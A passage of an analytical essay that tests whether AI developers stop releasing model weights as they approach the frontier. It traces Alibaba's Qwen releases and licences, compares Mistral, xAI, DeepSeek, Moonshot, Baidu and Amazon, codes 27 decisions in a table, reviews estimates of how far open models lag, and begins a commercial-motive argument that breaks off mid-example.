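Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 only after it had better models to sell. But Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, published the weights of its strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, about ten days after launching it as a paid service at the start of August 2026. Alibaba had kept its previous flagship closed in May, and observers had concluded that it was turning away from open weights.

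Mistral and xAI mostly fit the pattern of companies closing their best models as they catch up. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not, and Baidu and Amazon opened models after years of keeping them closed.

### Alibaba's first closed flagship

Published accounts disagree about when Alibaba first kept a flagship model closed. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says the company's closed Max line began in January 2025, while *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Alibaba's top models as closed since late 2025. Alibaba's own pages show that both dates are too late.

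Alibaba launched its first language model, Tongyi Qianwen, in April 2023. Alibaba (2023) announced version 2.0 that October, with a few hundred billion parameters, and offered it through a website, an app and an API. The company had released its first downloadable model, the much smaller Qwen-7B, in August 2023. Four months after that release, the Qwen team wrote that it had built models in five sizes and opened four, and described the largest as proprietary. Alibaba therefore had no early period of opening its largest models, and almost from the start it used tiered release, opening smaller models while keeping the largest closed.

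The company still presented itself as committed to openness. At the launch of Tongyi Qianwen 2.0, a closed model, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said the company aimed to be "the most open cloud in the era of AI". According to a press release reprinted by Thailand4, opening Qwen-7B would help small firms use AI and bring "collective wisdom" to open-source communities. Alibaba also rents out the computers that many of those firms would use to run the model.

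For a long time, people who used only the open models missed very little. In spring 2024 the Qwen team released Qwen-Max-0428 through an API and an app, without weights. It reached the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena scores work much like chess ratings. If one model leads another by *d* points, voters should prefer it in this share of comparisons:

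1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Alibaba's closed model, Qwen-Max-0428, scored 1186 and its best open model scored 1172. That 14-point lead means voters should have preferred the closed model about 52% of the time.

Something similar happened in September 2025, when Alibaba withheld the weights of its biggest model, the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* says that a preview version ranked third on the same website's text leaderboard, ahead of a version of GPT-5. But *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reports that Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3-Max slightly below an open Qwen model less than a quarter of its size, so it was not clearly Alibaba's best model.

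| Alibaba model | Launched | Rank at launch | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max-0428 | Spring 2024 | Top ten, Arena | Weights |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Third (preview), Arena | Weights |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | February 2026 | 13th, Epoch AI | Long context and built-in tools |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Late March 2026 | No figure | Weights |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | April 2026 | No figure | Weights |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Seventh, Artificial Analysis | Weights and size |
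| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Fifth, Artificial Analysis | Image input and built-in tools |

### The closures of spring 2026

Alibaba was unusually open in February 2026, when it published the weights of a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, which Alibaba (2026) also called Qwen3.5-Plus. According to Willison's *64 posts tagged “qwen”*, the Qwen researcher Junyang Lin explained that the paid Plus service was a hosted version of the same model. Alibaba was charging for convenience and for added features, which were web search, a tool for running code, and the ability to take in about four times as much text at once. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* gives the hosted version a capability score of 147, compared with 148 for an open-weight Alibaba model from the same week.

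This changed within two months. Alibaba launched Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, speech, images and video, only as an API service. Its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, had come with weights and an Apache 2.0 licence. The Decoder noted at the time that Alibaba had not published the new weights "yet", but they do not appear in the Qwen team's log of open releases, which runs to mid-August. On 2 April Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus, its third closed model in three days, Ding reported for Bloomberg in *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*.

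Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max were also closed, as was normal for the Max line. Alibaba Cloud offered Qwen3.6-Max-Preview through its API and its own chat website. Alibaba had changed its practice by closing the Plus and Omni models, the tier below Max.

When it launched Qwen3.6-Plus, Alibaba Cloud promised to keep supporting the open-source community with "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes". It published one on 16 April and another on 22 April. In the Qwen team's own tests, the second, with 27 billion parameters, beat February's 397-billion-parameter model on all the major coding benchmarks. A programmer with a good laptop could therefore run a better open model in April than in February, even though Alibaba had stopped releasing the weights of its best models.

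Qwen3.7-Max, launched in May, was the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, with 56.6 to the 57.2 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Alibaba disclosed less about it than about Qwen3-Max, leaving out even the number of parameters.

Alibaba's increasing restrictions fit the main claim only if the company was catching up, and the evidence that it was is thin. Its rankings of 13th in February and seventh in May come from two different indexes, and a preview of Qwen3-Max had already ranked third on Arena the previous September.

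Reporters gave financial reasons for the closures. Ding writes that Alibaba wanted to earn more from AI partly because its e-commerce business was struggling against domestic competitors. The Decoder adds that Alibaba's cloud division faced intense competition from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and that Alibaba was aiming for $100 billion in AI revenue over five years. Alibaba also began charging for Qwen Code, a programming tool.

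*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* also connects the change with leadership turnover on the Qwen team. Willison had noted several prominent departures in early March, after the open Qwen3.5 releases and a few weeks before the closures. The timing suggests a link, but the old leadership had kept the Max models closed for years, so the departures can explain at most the closure of Plus and Omni. The departures and the closures may also share a cause, if researchers left because Alibaba had decided to put revenue first.

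### Qwen3.8-Max and its weights

Moonshot, a much smaller Chinese company, unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and said it would publish the weights. Days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at a conference in Shanghai and claimed it was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Alibaba had released neither test results nor weights.

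On 3 August Alibaba (2026) announced that the model was available through its API and promised the weights for the following week. The Qwen team's log dates the release of the weights to 12 August, while Chinese reports give 13 August. On 14 August Alibaba also published Qwen3.8-27B, a version small enough for a laptop, under Apache 2.0.

Independent testers ranked Qwen3.8-Max a little lower than Alibaba had. It scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index and came fifth overall, behind Kimi K3 at 60 and a few closed models, the best of which was Claude Opus 5 at 63. On Arena, Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth for text and second for images.

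Alibaba's own results vary widely by subject. The Qwen team's model card reports that its model scored 93.0 on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, against 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.6 without tools, and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) calls the comparisons unreliable because the models ran inside different software with different time limits. Those differences could explain a small gap in scores, but probably not one of almost ten points.

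The release is therefore evidence against the main claim, because Alibaba restricted its best model less than it ever had, even though it had moved closer to the top. Between May and August, it rose from seventh to fifth on the Artificial Analysis index, and its flagship's score rose from 47 to 58 on the version of the index in use in August.

Alibaba didn't release everything, though. It did not disclose the training data, and the downloadable model reads only text and always reasons at length before answering. Customers of the hosted version can also send images and video, ask for quick answers and use Alibaba's built-in tools. The hosted model handles a million tokens of context by default, while the downloadable one starts at about 262,000 and can be extended to slightly more than a million. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn,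 describes this split as common. It gives the example of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, which opened its H3 video model but kept the features that most affect picture quality on its own servers.

Few people can run the model themselves. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, and the full version needs at least two servers full of the latest data-centre chips, though a heavily compressed copy fits on one. Most people who benefit will use the model through hosting companies that compete with Alibaba on price or privacy.

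Hosted customers also get improvements first. TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) reports that Alibaba upgraded the hosted model on 2 September after further training for coding and office work. Anyone still running the August weights had the older model.

### The terms on Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba wrote a new licence for the large model. People may use, change, host and sell the model, but bigger businesses must meet two conditions. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. A company that offers the model as a service, or sells an AI assistant for work, needs Alibaba's permission once its corporate group earns more than $50 million over 12 months.

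Wallstreetcn and Forkast contrast this with the Apache 2.0 licence that Alibaba used for many Qwen models. But Alibaba had restricted large users before. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered its early models, required permission for any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users. Willison's *62 posts tagged “qwen”* records that in June 2024 Alibaba moved the smaller Qwen2 models to Apache 2.0 but kept the old terms for the largest open one.

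The new licence is looser than the old one for some companies and tighter for others. A game publisher with 150 million monthly players that wanted to use a Qwen model to write dialogue would have had to ask Alibaba under the old licence. Under the new one, it can go ahead if it shows the model's name. But a hosting company with 5 million users and $60 million in yearly revenue, which could have sold access to the old model without asking, now has to negotiate.

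Forkast argues that Alibaba is protecting its own platform, and the details support this. Alibaba sells Qwen3.8-Max through an API and through QwenWork, its new workplace assistant, and larger competitors need permission to use the model in either kind of business. Meta and Moonshot set a lower ceiling, $20 million, for companies that host their models. Alibaba's ceiling is higher but also applies to companies that offer workplace assistants.

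### Why Alibaba changed course

Competition from Moonshot is the most obvious explanation. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release as an answer to Kimi K3. It notes that Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese laboratories took turns leading in open weights while Alibaba kept its best models closed. Alibaba can't have built a model of this size within a few days of K3, but it could have decided how to release it in that time.

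The explanation also makes commercial sense. If Alibaba had kept Qwen3.8-Max closed, some customers would still have paid for it, but developers could have downloaded a slightly stronger model instead. Alibaba's prices suggest that it was under competitive pressure. It charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, 20% less than for the weaker Qwen3.7-Max.

According to Willison, the analyst Ben Thompson suspected that Alibaba had been influenced by a recent speech in which Xi Jinping, China's leader, urged people to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". A large Chinese company has good reason to listen to such a speech. But the speech, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's preview came so close together that it is hard to separate political influence from competition. Political pressure alone would not explain the licence terms, which protect Alibaba's sales.

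Alibaba's finances had not changed much since April, and it still wanted revenue from AI, but it opened the model anyway. Forkast reports that the shares rose 7% in Hong Kong, which suggests investors approved. So whether a company closes its best model depends on what its competitors are giving away as well as on its wish for revenue.

### Mistral and xAI

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, became known for publishing weights. It released its first model that September and the stronger Mixtral 8x7B in December, both under Apache 2.0. On 26 February 2024 it launched Mistral Large as a closed model. Mistral said that only GPT-4 was better among models available through an API. It also announced a partnership in which Microsoft would offer the model to its cloud customers, and Microsoft made a small investment in the company.

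Mistral published weights while it was behind and stopped when it was nearly level with OpenAI, which seems to fit the claim that developers close their models as they near the frontier. But it also gained a major sales channel at the same time, so the need for revenue explains the decision equally well.

Mistral reopened in stages. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research and non-commercial use, but businesses that wanted to run the model themselves had to buy a licence. Meta had released the largest Llama 3.1 the day before, too late to have prompted the decision, though Mistral had probably expected it. Alderson counts Mistral's varying conditions on commercial use as part of a general tightening, but this model was more open than its predecessor, which was fully closed.

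In May 2025 Mistral launched Medium 3, another closed model, and hinted that an open large one would follow within weeks. Large 3 came out almost seven months later, in December 2025, under Apache 2.0. It ranked sixth among open-weight models on Arena, so Mistral had fallen well behind by then. In late October 2026 Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Large 4 was presumably at least as far behind the closed frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model by Raschka's calculation.

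Mistral mostly fits the claim. It closed its best model when it was near the frontier and released the weights of its best model after falling behind. The exception is Medium 3, which it kept closed when it was already behind.

| Developer and model | Launched | Standing at launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Second to GPT-4, by Mistral's account | Withheld |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Sixth among open-weight models, Arena | Released at launch |
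| xAI Grok-1 | November 2023 | Above GPT-3.5, by xAI's tests | Released March 2024 |
| xAI Grok 2 | August 2024 | Near the top of Arena | Released August 2025 |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | First, Artificial Analysis | Withheld at launch |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | About level with OpenAI's o1 | Released at launch |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | First among open-weight models | Released within weeks |
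| Baidu Ernie 4.5 | March 2025 | Above GPT-4.5 on some tests, by Baidu's account | Released June 2025 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | About six months behind the frontier | Released at launch |

xAI, Elon Musk's company, has usually released a model's weights once it was out of date. Its first release was a partial exception. On 11 March 2024, less than two weeks after he sued OpenAI, Musk promised to open Grok. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 six days later, under Apache 2.0, when it was still the newest Grok that people could use. Eleven days after that, xAI announced Grok-1.5. Musk's quarrel with OpenAI probably affected the timing, since he was open to an obvious charge of hypocrisy while his own model was closed.

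In February 2025 Musk said that xAI would release Grok 2's weights once Grok 3 was mature, probably within a few months. xAI released them six months later, on 23 August, after launching Grok 4, which Artificial Analysis had ranked first in the world. The licence forbade people to use Grok 2 to train other large models, a condition that Grok-1's licence didn't have. Musk then said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. On that schedule, Grok 3 would have been a year old when its weights came out, and xAI was already selling the stronger Grok 4.

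xAI therefore supports the claim fairly well. It published a current model while it was well behind OpenAI and a year-old one when it had caught up. It gained little commercially from waiting so long, however, because by August 2025 people could download much better models than Grok 2 from Chinese companies.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot stay open

DeepSeek was closer to the frontier than it had ever been with R1, its best model, and it released the weights immediately, on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's closed model o1, the full version of which had launched only the month before.

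DeepSeek also relaxed its terms. Its earlier V3 model came with a list of forbidden uses, but it released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Alderson, who thinks licences are generally tightening, names DeepSeek as an exception.

DeepSeek's later releases are weaker evidence, because the company had fallen further behind the frontier. Willison reports that the August 2026 version of its V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion parameters, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above Alibaba's laptop-sized model and ten below the best closed model. Even if developers do stop releasing weights as they near the frontier, a company that far behind would still release them.

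Moonshot is a stronger counterexample, because it opened its flagships while it was catching up. It began with a closed chatbot. In the first half of 2025 it released the weights of several smaller models, but it kept its flagships closed until that July, when it released the weights of Kimi K2. By the end of July 2026 it had also released the weights of Kimi K3, as it had promised at the model's launch. K3 trailed Claude Opus 5 by only three points on the Artificial Analysis index and was ahead of every other open-weight model. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro as well that November.

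According to Wallstreetcn, Moonshot also used its technical report on K3 to systematically describe the computing systems behind the model's training, which Alibaba did not do for Qwen3.8-Max.

But Moonshot has tightened its licence. BestHub reports that the Kimi K2.5 licence required commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Alderson found the same clause in K2.6. The K3 licence also required hosting companies above a revenue ceiling to reach an agreement with Moonshot. MiniMax's licence for M2.7 is stricter still. According to BestHub, it is labelled "MIT-style" but requires written permission for any commercial use, including paid products built on a modified version.

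Moonshot attached more conditions to its weights as it approached the frontier, and Alibaba did the same when it opened its first Max model. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that companies near the frontier still publish their best models but stop larger competitors from selling them freely. These conditions make little practical difference to a hospital or university that wants to run the model itself.

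### Baidu and Amazon open from behind

Baidu, China's largest search engine company, was once the country's best-known advocate of closed models. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in April 2024 that open models would fall further and further behind. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open its next model, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June. It published ten versions on schedule under the Apache 2.0 licence, the largest with 424 billion parameters.

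Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much opening a company's best models could help people adopt them. That is a commercial reason, and it reflects Baidu's position at the time, since its chatbot had lost an early lead in China. Baidu did not stay fully open. It launched its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, in November 2025 without releasing the weights.

Amazon took a similar step on 1 December 2026, when it released the weights of Ergo. It had previously offered its main language models, Nova, only as a service. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Raschka puts Ergo about six months behind the best closed models, which still makes it the strongest American open-weight model. Amazon also has little revenue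 at stake from top-tier models of its own, because many of its cloud customers already use Anthropic's.

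## Does openness reliably recede near the frontier?

Baidu and Amazon opened models while they were behind, but DeepSeek and Moonshot published their best weights while they were catching up. Anyone can pick examples to support either side, so it helps to count all the decisions in one table.

### The coding rule

The table lists decisions that changed what outsiders could do with a developer's best model or learn about it. "Closed" means the developer restricted more than before, and "opened" means it restricted less. If openness reliably recedes near the frontier, developers should close after gaining ground on the leader and open after losing ground.

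A developer gains ground if its best model moves closer to the leader's, measured in months, test scores or rank, or if the developer takes or extends the lead. Where the evidence doesn't show which way a developer had moved, the table lists the direction as "unclear", and the decision counts neither for nor against the claim.

The lags are approximate. Raschka calculated those for R1, Kimi K3 and Ergo. Most of the others are measured from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. For example, Epoch AI scores Muse Spark at 155.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 155.3 two months earlier, so Meta was about two months behind. Llama 2, Mistral Large and Grok-1 were all weaker than GPT-4, so their lags are at least the time between GPT-4's launch and their own. Stability's figures are based on its own claims.

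| Decision | Date | Lag | Ground | Direction | What changed | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 held back | Feb 2019 | 0 | Gained | Closed | Weights | Yes |
| OpenAI, full GPT-2 | Nov 2019 | Near 0 | Lost | Opened | Weights | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0 | Gained | Closed | Weights | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 0 | Gained | Closed | Research | Yes |
| Google, LaMDA | May 2021 | Unknown | Unclear | Closed | Weights | Unclear |
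| Google, papers and PaLM 2 | Feb–May 2023 | Unknown | Lost | Closed | Research | No |
| Google DeepMind, embargo | Reported Apr 2025 | Near 0 | Gained | Closed | Research | Yes |
| Stability AI, membership | Dec 2023 | Unknown | Unclear | Closed | Licence | Unclear |
| Stability AI, SD 3 | Apr 2024 | Near 0 | Gained | Closed | Weights | Yes |
| Stability AI, Community License | Jul 2024 | Unknown | Unclear | Opened | Licence | Unclear |
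| Stability AI, SD 3.5 | Oct 2024 | Near 0 | Gained | Opened | Weights | No |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | Over 4 months | Unclear | Opened | Weights | Unclear |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | 2 months | Gained | Closed | Weights | Yes |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | Over 11 months | Gained | Closed | Weights | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | Jul 2024 | Unknown | Unclear | Opened | Weights | Unclear |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Unknown | Lost | Closed | Weights | No |
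| Mistral Large 3 | Dec 2025 | Unknown | Lost | Opened | Weights | Yes |
| xAI, Grok-1 | Mar 2024 | Over 12 months | Lost | Opened | Weights | Yes |
| xAI, Grok-1.5 | Mar 2024 | Unknown | Unclear | Closed | Weights | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Jan 2025 | 4 months | Gained | Opened | Licence | No |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 7 months | Unclear | Opened | Weights | Unclear |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 3 months | Gained | Closed | Licence | Yes |
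| Alibaba, Qwen3.6-Plus | Apr 2026 | 8 months | Unclear | Closed | Weights | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | Aug 2026 | Over 3 months | Gained | Opened | Weights | No |
| Baidu, Ernie 4.5 | Jun 2025 | Unknown | Lost | Opened | Weights | Yes |
| Baidu, Ernie 5.0 | Nov 2025 | Unknown | Unclear | Closed | Weights | Unclear |
| Amazon, Ergo | Dec 2026 | 6 months | Unclear | Opened | Weights | Unclear |

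### Counting the moves

These 11 developers made 27 moves, closing 15 times and opening 12 times. Twelve moves fit the claim that developers become less open as they near the frontier, five contradict it, and ten are unclear.

Some people would not count a licence fee or a delayed paper as closing a model. Excluding those cases removes seven rows. Of the 20 decisions about weights that remain, nine fit the claim, three contradict it and eight are unclear. Leaving aside the unclear cases, the claim is right in nine of 12, about the same rate as the 12 of 17 before the exclusion. But developers opened weights in ten of the 20 decisions and closed them in the other ten, so the record doesn't show a steady retreat from open weights.

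The table also leaves out five occasions when a developer released the weights of a weaker or older model and kept its best one closed: Gemma, gpt-oss, Grok 2, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. Including them would bring the number of times a developer opened weights to 15. They don't test a claim about best models, but if they were included, Grok 2 and Muse Spark Open would count against it, because xAI and Meta had both moved closer to the frontier by then.

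A few of the codings are debatable. Mistral Large was second only to GPT-4 by Mistral's account, which suggests the company was close to the frontier, but GPT-4 had already been out for more than 11 months. Alibaba's move in April 2026 could arguably count as a fit, because Epoch AI's scores put the hosted version of Qwen3.5 about ten months behind the frontier and Qwen3.6-Plus about eight. But the plausible ranges around those scores, roughly 143 to 153 and 145 to 156, overlap so much that the difference means little.

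A list of changes has a bigger flaw, which is that it omits developers who gained ground and changed nothing. Five times in the table, a developer that had been publishing its weights gained ground and withheld them: GPT-2, GPT-3, Mistral Large, Stable Diffusion 3 and Muse Spark. Three other developers, or the same ones at other times, gained ground and went on publishing:

- **Meta** released Llama 3.1 when it was only 71 days behind, by Raschka's calculation.
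- **DeepSeek** released V3 in December 2024 about ten months behind the frontier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis of Artificial Analysis scores. It released R1 less than four weeks later, when Raschka puts it 130 days behind.
- **Moonshot** was about seven months behind with Kimi K2, six with K2.5, five with K2.6, three with K3 and two with K3.1 Pro. It published the weights every time.

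The pattern is far from reliable. In five of eight cases, developers stopped releasing model weights after moving closer to the frontier. If each of Moonshot's later releases counts as a separate case, the share falls below half.

### Are the best models closed, or do developers close as they improve?

On almost any recent date, the best models were closed. In Mozilla's snapshot of the Artificial Analysis index from 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

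To test whether developers close their models when they get good, one has to follow the same developer over time. A snapshot of which models are open and which are closed would look the same if no developer had ever changed its policy. Anthropic has kept its Claude models closed and has often been in the lead. Moonshot has published every flagship since Kimi K2, and in that time it went from seven months behind the best model to two months behind, while the best model was always a closed one.

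The largest set of releases with measured distances from the frontier has the same limitation. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied how American bond yields moved around 47 model releases, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, between November 2022 and August 2025. He compared each model's Arena rating with that of the best model available on the day of release, using the highest rating when a release included several versions. The open models tended to be further from the frontier.

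His list is little help in judging whether developers change course, though. Anthropic and xAI account for 12 of the closed releases, and Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek for 18 of the open ones. Only Google and OpenAI have both open and closed releases on the list, and their open ones, the Gemma models and gpt-oss, were weaker than the models those companies kept closed. The list omits Mistral Large, Alibaba's closed Max models and everything from Moonshot. These choices are reasonable for a study of bond markets, but they exclude most of the cases in which a developer switched.

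### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to ten. The researchers mostly agree that open models trail, but they measure different things.

Raschka's figure of about three months is for a single model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December 2026, it scored 337 on the index he uses, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Epoch AI's four-month estimate is an average for early 2026 and corresponds to a gap of 8 points on Epoch's scale (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

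Mozilla uses data from METR, a group that measures how long a task a model can handle. METR times skilled people on each task and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's fit to these data gives a lag of 4.4 months. It also finds that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the closed leader can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

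2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measure how long open models take to overtake a particular closed model. They divide the history of language models into three eras and choose different tests for each. An updated R1 took 8.5 months to match the first big reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the AI agent era. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. But the leader keeps improving too, so the gap can reopen at every breakthrough even if catch-up times are short.

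How far open models lag also depends on the subject. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, trailed by more than most general estimates suggest. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to what a customer with an unusual task would experience.

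| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average over five months, many tests combined | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to pass Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

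These disagreements affect the case histories too. Llama 3.1 is one of the best counterexamples to the claim that openness recedes near the frontier, because Raschka puts it just 71 days behind, counting from the launch of GPT-4o. But by Cloutier and colleagues' figures, Meta was still clearly behind when it published the weights. On the tests they chose for that period, Llama 3.1 scored 86 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, and no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

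### Did developers near the frontier disclose less?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on research disclosure. It scores companies on whether they publish each of 100 pieces of information, such as the size of their training data, the computing power they used and the risks they tested for. Two researchers score each item separately and settle any disagreements. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

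Meta and Mistral lost the most points on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, though both were behind the frontier when they released the models assessed in the 2025 edition, Llama 4 and Medium 3. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29, falling from 60 to 31 according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. OpenAI lost 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. If falling behind made developers more open, Meta and Mistral should have disclosed more.

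The comparison between years is shaky, however. Wan and colleagues made the index stricter in 2025 and kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, so part of the fall comes from harder questions. In 2024, companies also had to submit their own reports to take part. In 2025, the researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies that didn't submit one, including Mistral and Anthropic. A company that stops submitting reports may lose points without hiding anything new. Missing reports can't be the whole explanation, since Meta submitted one and still lost 29 points, while Anthropic lost only 5 without one.

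Comparing scores within one year avoids the problem that the index's questions change between years, and this comparison gives the claim some support. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about the models that probably took the most computing power to train, which are mostly frontier models. But publishing weights did not guarantee disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all assessed on open-weight models, averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies.

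### Reasons to distrust the count

Eleven developers is a small sample, and they watch each other. Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, for example, so those two rows are not independent. Repeated decisions by one company aren't independent either, and OpenAI made three of the nine decisions about weights that fit the claim.

The choice of cases also favors the claim. OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Meta are famous examples because they became more restrictive. Seven of their moves fit the claim and two contradict it, compared with five that fit and three that contradict it among the other seven developers. Those seven are not a random sample either, because people write about companies that change course. A company that has always published its weights, or never has, doesn't appear in the table.

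Training also became much more expensive over the same years. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3. A developer that catches up has usually just trained its most expensive model, so it may withhold the weights because of the training cost rather than its rank. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower than the open Qwen model released two months earlier, but took three times as much computation by Epoch AI's rough estimate. Alibaba may have kept Qwen3-Max closed because of that cost, since its rank can't explain why it withheld the weaker model.

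The pattern may also vary by country. Björkegren notes that Chinese laboratories tend to publish their weights while many American ones don't. In the table, two moves by Chinese developers fit the claim and two contradict it, while ten moves by other developers fit it and three contradict it. The claim may therefore describe American and European companies better than AI developers in general, though four moves are far too few to establish a difference.

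Finally, a developer knows about models the public hasn't seen. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. During that time, outsiders would have judged OpenAI by GPT-3.5, while its leaders knew they were far ahead. A developer that seems to have closed its models without gaining ground may therefore have gained a lot in private.

### What would have refuted the claim?

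Developers do not reliably stop releasing model weights as they near the frontier. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when it was about two months behind the leader, and Alibaba reopened its best model after moving up the rankings. Mistral, by contrast, closed Medium 3 when it was already trailing.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that gaining ground makes a developer more likely to close. Among the decisions about weights, developers that had gained ground closed five times and opened twice, while those that had lost ground opened four times and closed once. But the pattern is much weaker once developers that gained ground and kept publishing are included.

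Since OpenAI withheld GPT-3, no developer has published the weights of a language model that led every closed rival overall. Moonshot has come within about two months of the lead, but it is unknown how it would release a model that took first place.

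## Would a commercial motive lead developers to close as they gain ground?

A developer that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. If it publishes them, other companies can host the same model and charge little more than the cost of running it, because they didn't pay to train it. The developer then has to lower its price or lose customers. A better model usually brings in more revenue, so a company has more to lose from a release as it catches up with the leaders. Whether it closes its models also depends on what it would gain by publishing them.

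### What a company gains by giving a model away

Some developers sell a complement, a product that people buy more of when another product is cheap, as they buy more ink when printers are cheap. Cheap AI models help Nvidia sell chips and Alibaba rent out computers, and Meta can use them to improve the apps that carry its advertising. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach more of its ore and profits from that ore even if competitors copy the technique.

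The complements argument explains why a company might publish a model it already has better than it explains why a company would train one to give away. Nvidia sells more chips when any good model is free, whoever made it, so a company in its position could leave the cost of training to somebody else. But a company that publishes its own model also gets outsiders working on that model. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found that research activity among language-model researchers rose significantly after Meta released LLaMA.

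A company that trails the leaders has little revenue to lose by publishing its model, because few customers will pay much for it, and it needs people to notice it. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3* argues that Chinese laboratories first published their models for a practical reason, to gain users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area.

Openness also helps with hiring, as Sutskever wrote in his 2016 email to Musk. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, points out that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. He adds that this probably matters most to talented young people with few other ways to prove themselves.

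Like Sutskever, Bostrom considers starting open and closing later. He adds that if a company can reverse its openness, outsiders can't treat that openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. His paper is about whether openness is good for the world and sets aside the tactics of individual companies, so he doesn't estimate how strong any of these motives are.

He notes that inventors who publish an idea may still have the market to themselves for a while, because competitors need time to copy it. This applies to research papers but hardly to weights, since a hosting company can start selling access to them the day they come out. A company that wants to protect its sales should therefore withhold weights well before papers, which helps to explain why OpenAI and Google both did so.

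### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company sells access to its model and earns a yearly margin, meaning its revenue minus the cost of running the model. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies take 60% of that margin. In return it gains users, recruits and outside improvements that are worth some amount of money each year. Publishing pays if:
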